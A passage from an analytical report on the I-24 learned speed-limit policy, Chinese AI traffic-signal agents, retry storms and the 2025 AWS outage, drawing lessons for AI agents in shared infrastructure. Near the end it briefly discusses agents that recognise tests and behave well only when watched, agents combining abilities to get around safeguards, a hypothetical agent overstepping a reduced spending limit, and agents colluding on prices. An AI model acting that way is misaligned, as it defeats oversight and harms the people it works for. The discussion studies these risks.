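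Gu and Han report an 18.1% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but their table shows 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.3, an increase of 16%. The reported reduction would be correct if the 34 were a misprint for 24. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) repeats the 18.1% but presents it as the fall in all crashes, which is three times the overall fall in Gu and Han's figures.

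The evidence on secondary crashes, which happen in the queue behind an earlier crash, is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that secondary crashes halved, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Gu and Han counted 213 in the two years before the signs and 174 in the two years after, a fall of 18%, although their text gives it as 13.8%. Most of that fall came in the first year. In the year to June 2025, the only full year in their data under the learned policy, they counted 96, against 97 in the last year without signs. Their count of all crashes rose from 1,468 to 1,543, which conflicts with the 16% reduction the state reported. The state's count and theirs may cover different stretches of road or come from different databases.

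Gu and Han say they did not evaluate the AI system because it arrived in late summer 2025. But the state dates the learned policy to March 2024, as do Zhang and colleagues, so it controlled the signs for about 16 of the 24 months in Gu and Han's "after" period. Gu and Han may mean another part of the software, such as the part that recommends detours.

### Slower journeys and the value of the project

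Fewer crashes may have come with slower journeys. Gu and Han found that after the signs went live, typical peak delay per mile rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes westbound, or 41%, and by about 9% eastbound. Congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they think is probably due to the signs' cautious settings. But westbound traffic also grew, by 6% based on their mileage figures (they report 10.3%), and travel times were already rising before the signs arrived, so the signs caused an unknown part of the extra delay.

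Drivers' compliance with the signs is just as hard to establish. Gu and Han found that it was high in the slow lane and much lower in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters into Nashville. But when a sign shows the speed at which jammed traffic is already moving, compliance is nearly perfect because nobody can go faster.

These uncertainties affect estimates of the project's value. The state calculates a return of $4.98 for every dollar spent, and Gu and Han calculate $1.13. The state assumes a 15-year life and discounts future benefits by 3.1% a year, while Gu and Han use 10 years and 7%. The state also counts one avoided death a year, valued at $13.2 million, or 44% of its estimated annual savings from crashes. That figure rests on a drop from nine fatal crashes to eight, which could easily be chance. Gu and Han leave out deaths for lack of evidence. They also leave out travel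 time, because it got worse. Both calculations cover the gantries and other equipment as well as the software, so neither shows whether the learned policy was worth its cost.

### The comparison that nobody ran

The state did not want to turn the signs off for a test, because the public would have lost any benefits the signs provided. It could have kept them on and run a switchback experiment, alternating between the older rule and the learned policy. Both systems were already running on live data, so this would have needed little new equipment.

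Such a test would have needed nearly seven years to detect a 14% difference in crashes, with about 40 months on each system, because only 18.4 crashes a month happen while the signs are active. Using the state's fuller records, which contain about 64 rear-end crashes a month, would shorten the test to about two years. Both estimates are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They also assume that crashes vary only by chance, so a real test would probably need longer. Effects on speed, sudden braking and delay would show up much sooner.

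Alternating between the two systems is harder to justify now that camera data show the older rule misses more than twice as many warnings as the new policy. The best time for the test was early 2024, when the new policy had passed its open-loop checks and nobody yet knew which system was better.

### The road in 2026

Zhang and colleagues described the policy as still in operation in 2025, and CPS-VO counted 70 million decisions in the policy's first year. The federal summaries from July 2026 cover past results but not whether the policy still sets the limits. The Duck's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* (2026) reports that the state and a private partner reached commercial close on 30 September on a concession to add toll lanes, valued at $24.8 billion. Roadworks will bring temporary limits that the policy has no information about, and the new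 lanes could move the bottlenecks. Before these changes, the operator should repeat the simulation and open-loop tests with the new layout.

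## What carries over to AI agents in shared infrastructure

The policy on Interstate 24 can only choose one of five speed limits, while an AI agent can do far more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "AI agent" to mean a large language model with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. In China, systems also called AI agents already time traffic lights.

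### Signal agents in Beijing and Shanghai

Since June 2026, Beijing's Chaoyang district has used a system from China TransInfo to time the lights at 62 intersections. The system has five agents, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). One looks for more than 30 kinds of problem, such as a queue that reaches back into the previous intersection. Another works out new timings, a third sends them to the lights, a fourth evaluates the results and a fifth handles coordination. The system checks the whole area every 15 to 20 minutes. Police officers used to check it by going through reports intersection by intersection.

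A large AI model helps to control 19 intersections in Beijing's Haidian district. It drafts about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and a congested junction gets 1 to 15 extra seconds of green, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Shanghai's much larger system covers more than 1,200 intersections, 15 main road sections and five central areas, according to People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026). Near Changhai Hospital, the system traced a regular jam to cars queueing for a full car park, and the traffic authority then adjusted 20 junctions in the area.

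| Place | Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang Road, Beijing | Stops on a round trip past 58 signals fell from 18–19 to 7–8 outside peak hours | Earlier signals, dates not given |
| Main junctions in Chaoyang | Average delay fell by more than 15% | Not given |
| 13 junctions in Haidian | Speed rose by about 21%, and a congestion index fell by about 19% | Apparently fixed timing |
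| Shanghai | Speed rose by 4.1% at intersections, 14.3% on road sections and 12% in central areas | Not given |
| Around Changhai Hospital | Speed rose by 13.2% while traffic grew by 14.9% | Before the changes, from navigation data |

None of these reports names an outside evaluator or describes a control group. Beijing Daily compares the new lights with ones that repeat the same timings all day, which is an easy baseline to beat. In Cambridge, a learned system only matched conventional signals that engineers had just recalibrated. Engineers can also coordinate lights along a main road without AI, so that drivers meet one green after another. The Chaoyang system's first three months included the school holidays, which may also have helped its results.

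The drop from 18 or 19 stops to 7 or 8 applies to one road outside peak hours. The same article reports a 25.2% fall in stops on main roads after the system introduced coordinated green lights. It gives no waiting times for pedestrians or side-street drivers, who may wait longer so that traffic on the main road can move more smoothly.

The Beijing News opinion piece *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) warns that Beijing's AI signal control depends heavily on sensors and network links. It calls for a thorough plan for people to take over and quickly restore conventional control if equipment fails, the weather is extreme or the network goes down. In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still called the system a pilot, so it belongs with the limited trials. Neither newspaper describes an existing takeover plan.

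It is also unclear how much these systems resemble the agents that Reid and colleagues discuss. The five in Chaoyang could be conventional programs that each pass their results to the next. A buyer should ask what each one can change, and whether anything checks a new timing plan before it reaches the lights.

### Operators and users

Most AI agents use shared infrastructure but don't operate it. For example, they search a database, book a flight or run code on a cloud computer. These agents are like senders on the internet. Each one's requests are a tiny part of the load, but thousands of similar agents can overload a service together, and usually nobody is in charge of all of them. An agent that operates infrastructure is more like a traffic-signal controller, because one bad decision affects everyone who passes through.

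Agents can affect each other this way without exchanging messages. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. But they did find coding agents that run several helpers in parallel, and customers' own agents beginning to use company websites.

### When a thousand agents retry at once

Suppose 1,000 agents each want to make one booking, and the booking service fails for 15 seconds. The service can normally complete 100 bookings per second or refuse 1,000 requests per second, because refusing a request takes a tenth as much work. It has to complete or refuse each request in the same second the request arrives.

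If every agent retries once a second, the service spends all its capacity refusing requests. It completes no bookings even after engineers have fixed the original fault, so the agents keep retrying. If the agents instead wait 1 second before the first retry and double the wait each time, they retry less often but still all at the same moments. Choosing a random moment within each interval spreads the retries out.

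| Retry rule | Load after the repair | Bookings completed |
|---|---|---|
| Every second, all together | 1,000 requests per second | None |
| Once in every second, at a random moment | 1,000 requests per second | None |
| Growing delays, all together | 1,000 requests at once after 15, 31 and 63 seconds, and so on | None |
| Growing delays, each at a random moment | About 63 requests per second | All 1,000 within 31 seconds of the failure |

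Increasing the delays reduces the average load, and randomizing them breaks up the bursts. In this example, both are necessary. Ordinary software should generate the random numbers, because copies of one language model may tend to pick the same "random" number.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends both measures and a limit on retries. Its *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. In its example, a request passes through five layers of software. If each layer makes three attempts, a failing database at the bottom can receive 3⁵ = 243 requests. An agent that tries the whole task three times would raise that to 729.

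Retrying can also repeat an action. If an agent orders a laptop and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may buy another one. AWS advises against retrying such requests unless the service can recognise a duplicate. Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* says that most of AWS's customer software kits now support growing, random delays between retries. An agent that writes its own script may not use these delays.

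Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, explains that such delays help with a long overload only if they reduce the total amount of work. If 150 new agents arrived at the booking service every second, the backlog would grow by at least 50 per second however long each one waited. Brooker argues that TCP's method works on the internet because relatively few senders share a link and slowing each one down reduces the total load.

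An agent that waits for each answer before sending its next request slows down when the service does, like a sender that responds to congestion, but an agent that responds to a delay by starting ten helpers can add to the load. One remedy is a token bucket, in which each retry uses up a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. If all the helpers draw on the same bucket, starting more of them doesn't allow more retries. The service can also give each customer a fixed allowance, much as fair queueing does at a router.

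### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Infrastructure's own operating software can cause a similar collapse. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS in Northern Virginia disrupted many services. It began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two kinds of program kept the database's network addresses up to date. The Planner regularly produced a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of the Enactor then applied the plans to DNS, the internet's address book. The fault developed in four steps:

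1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its old check, overwrote the latest plan with its own outdated one.
4. The second Enactor, clearing out old plans, deleted the one that had just come into use. This removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

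Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. One reason was that the system managing AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was down, and then tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, a state that AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines to clear the queues.

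Later, new servers went into service before their network connections were ready. The automation removed them when they failed health checks and put them back when they passed. This activity overloaded the checking system and led it to take working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic removal.

The AWS outage shows that several copies of a program can cause a failure that testing one copy would miss. It isn't evidence that AI agents are more dangerous than conventional automation, because AWS's account doesn't mention any learned component. But an agent can also act on an outdated check, as the first Enactor did. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation. During the talks, its owner cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, and the agent then agrees to a price above the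 new limit. In both cases, the program should check immediately before acting, and what it checked should not be able to change in between.

AWS also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove and to slow incoming work when a queue gets long. These limits, like the ARPANET's cap on how much a link's routing metric could change at once, work whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent makes the decision.

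### Goals and tests

AI agents have almost the same problem with rewards that leave out other people. An agent's instructions usually describe what its user wants. Reid and colleagues note that developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. If the program checks only whether the agent found the right answer, an agent that sends 200 requests scores as well as one that sends two. Aligning each agent with its user doesn't solve this, because, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, well-aligned agents can still come into conflict when their users want different things.

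Unlike congestion controllers, AI agents may cooperate with others without being specifically rewarded for it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which copies of a language model repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later copies could adopt strategies that had worked. Copies of Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini was often below 60%. Those models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the differences between models suggest that an operator should measure cooperation again whenever it changes models.

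The bias in A/B tests carries over as well. Suppose 20 restaurant tables become free at unpredictable times, and 100 agents are each trying to book one. Agents that check every second will get more tables than agents that check every minute, so a small trial makes frequent checking look better. If all 100 check every second, they still get only 20 tables, but the restaurant's website receives 60 times as many requests as it would if they all checked every minute.

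Testing an agent alone can miss failures that occur when it meets an agent following a different rule, even if both rules are sensible. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. When the two versions were put together in simulated scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The researchers had built the conflict into the training, so this failure rate is not an estimate of how often agents will fail on real roads.

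Testing combinations is harder for agents than for congestion controllers. The Sussex researchers could install Cubic and BBRv3 next to each new design, but a company usually can't install another company's agent in its laboratory. Reid and colleagues suggest shared test environments or, failing that, simulated versions of the agents that a company expects to meet, although these have the same weakness as simulated drivers.

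Using copies of one model avoids some clashes between agents but makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per day of misreading an overload notice and sending requests without pause. If they fail independently, about ten do so on a typical day, and almost never more than 25. If they all run the same model and misread the same notice, all 1,000 may fail on one day in a hundred. The average is ten failures per day in both cases, but a service that can cope with 100 agents sending requests without pause would go down three or four times a year in the second case.

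*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that when companies run many agents on one model, each agent can be within acceptable limits while the whole group is not. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different firms may adopt the same strategy without any agreement. It also claims that correlated behaviour among people is always intentional, but rush-hour traffic is a counterexample. Unintended correlation is an old problem, but copies of a model can be much more alike than commuters are.

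Hammond and colleagues propose using a variety of models to reduce shared failures. But their driving experiment shows that agents with different conventions may not work together. An operator that mixes models should at least set common rules where the agents need to act the same way, such as how to respond when a service reports that it is overloaded.

### Guards, measurement and fallback

Guards carry over best when an agent has few possible actions, like the model in Haidian if all it can do is lengthen a green light by up to 15 seconds. A mask is much less useful for an agent with a command line, because the agent can often achieve the same effect with many different commands. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting agents' tools and giving them narrow goals and written procedures, but this removes some of the flexibility that makes an agent worth using.

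Independent measurement is at least as important for agents. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, the agent that evaluates the results is part of the system it evaluates. On I-24, separate cameras revealed missed warnings that didn't show up in the policy's own radar data. Beijing could similarly check the agent's evaluations against cameras or travel-time data that the signal agents don't use.

Each company whose agents use a service can record what its own agents do, but it may have no way to detect that they are contributing to a wider overload. Reid and colleagues propose shared incident reports and monitoring that combines data from all the participants. Their proposal is realistic in a marketplace whose owner can set conditions for joining, but much less so on the open internet.

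Fixed timing is a good candidate for a fallback in Beijing because it needs neither cameras nor network links. A fallback should also take over when a system gives bad answers, not only when it gives none. During the Amazon outage, AWS moved its customer-support site to another region. The site could bypass its account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system kept responding with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A confident wrong answer from an AI agent could get past the same kind of safeguard.

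Switching to a fallback has its own risks. AWS warns that automatic switches that cut off all calls to a failing service are hard to test and can considerably lengthen recovery. The city would need to rehearse returning all 62 junctions to conventional signal timing together, since a network failure could affect them all at once.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A simulator can send the I-24 policy exactly the numbers it would get on the road, so the policy cannot distinguish a test from real traffic. An AI agent, however, may read emails, file names and dates, any of which can reveal a test. Hammond and colleagues suggest including "honeypots", situations in which an agent appears to be unmonitored and has an opportunity to misbehave. If the agent recognises the test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave when it is really unmonitored.

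An open-loop test on live data avoids artificial scenes, but it is less informative for an agent than for a speed-limit controller. The I-24 researchers could compare each proposed speed limit with the traffic at that moment. An agent's next action often depends on the result of its last one. If it proposes restarting a server and nobody lets it, the test can't show what it would have done after the restart.

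Agents' mistakes may also be harder to undo. A queue of packets drains once senders slow down, but a payment or a leak of private data may be permanent, so operators can't rely on rollback alone. Reid and colleagues recommend a waiting period before some transactions become final, which gives people time to intervene.

Agents have one clear advantage over a TCP sender, which has to infer congestion from delays and lost packets. An agent can read a request to return in ten minutes, or negotiate a turn with other agents. The same ability creates a risk in markets, where agents could agree to keep prices high, while congestion controllers have no comparable way to make a deal.

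### What researchers on multi-agent risk make of it

Hammond and colleagues use older automation as evidence, including the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but didn't start it. One response was to halt trading temporarily. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar pauses for AI agents, as well as returning to earlier strategies when behaviour passes a threshold, staggering model updates, and limiting numbers by methods like congestion charging. Most of these measures are familiar from networks and roads.

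They also argue that the risks from groups of advanced agents are distinct from those of simpler technologies, and that solving the older problems won't necessarily solve the new ones, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison. Their examples include agents that combine abilities to get around safeguards that would stop each of them alone. Retry limits and speed caps would do little about that. Reid and colleagues are similarly cautious about the reverse comparison, saying only that their framework may apply to narrow reinforcement learning.

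Experts agree less on whether groups of agents are a separate danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant describes multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Another worries that people will lose track of millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody intended. The Amazon outage fits the first view, since the surrounding systems made a small timing error serious. The evidence for the second view has so far come mostly from small experiments and hypothetical cases, partly because few companies had yet connected their agents on purpose.
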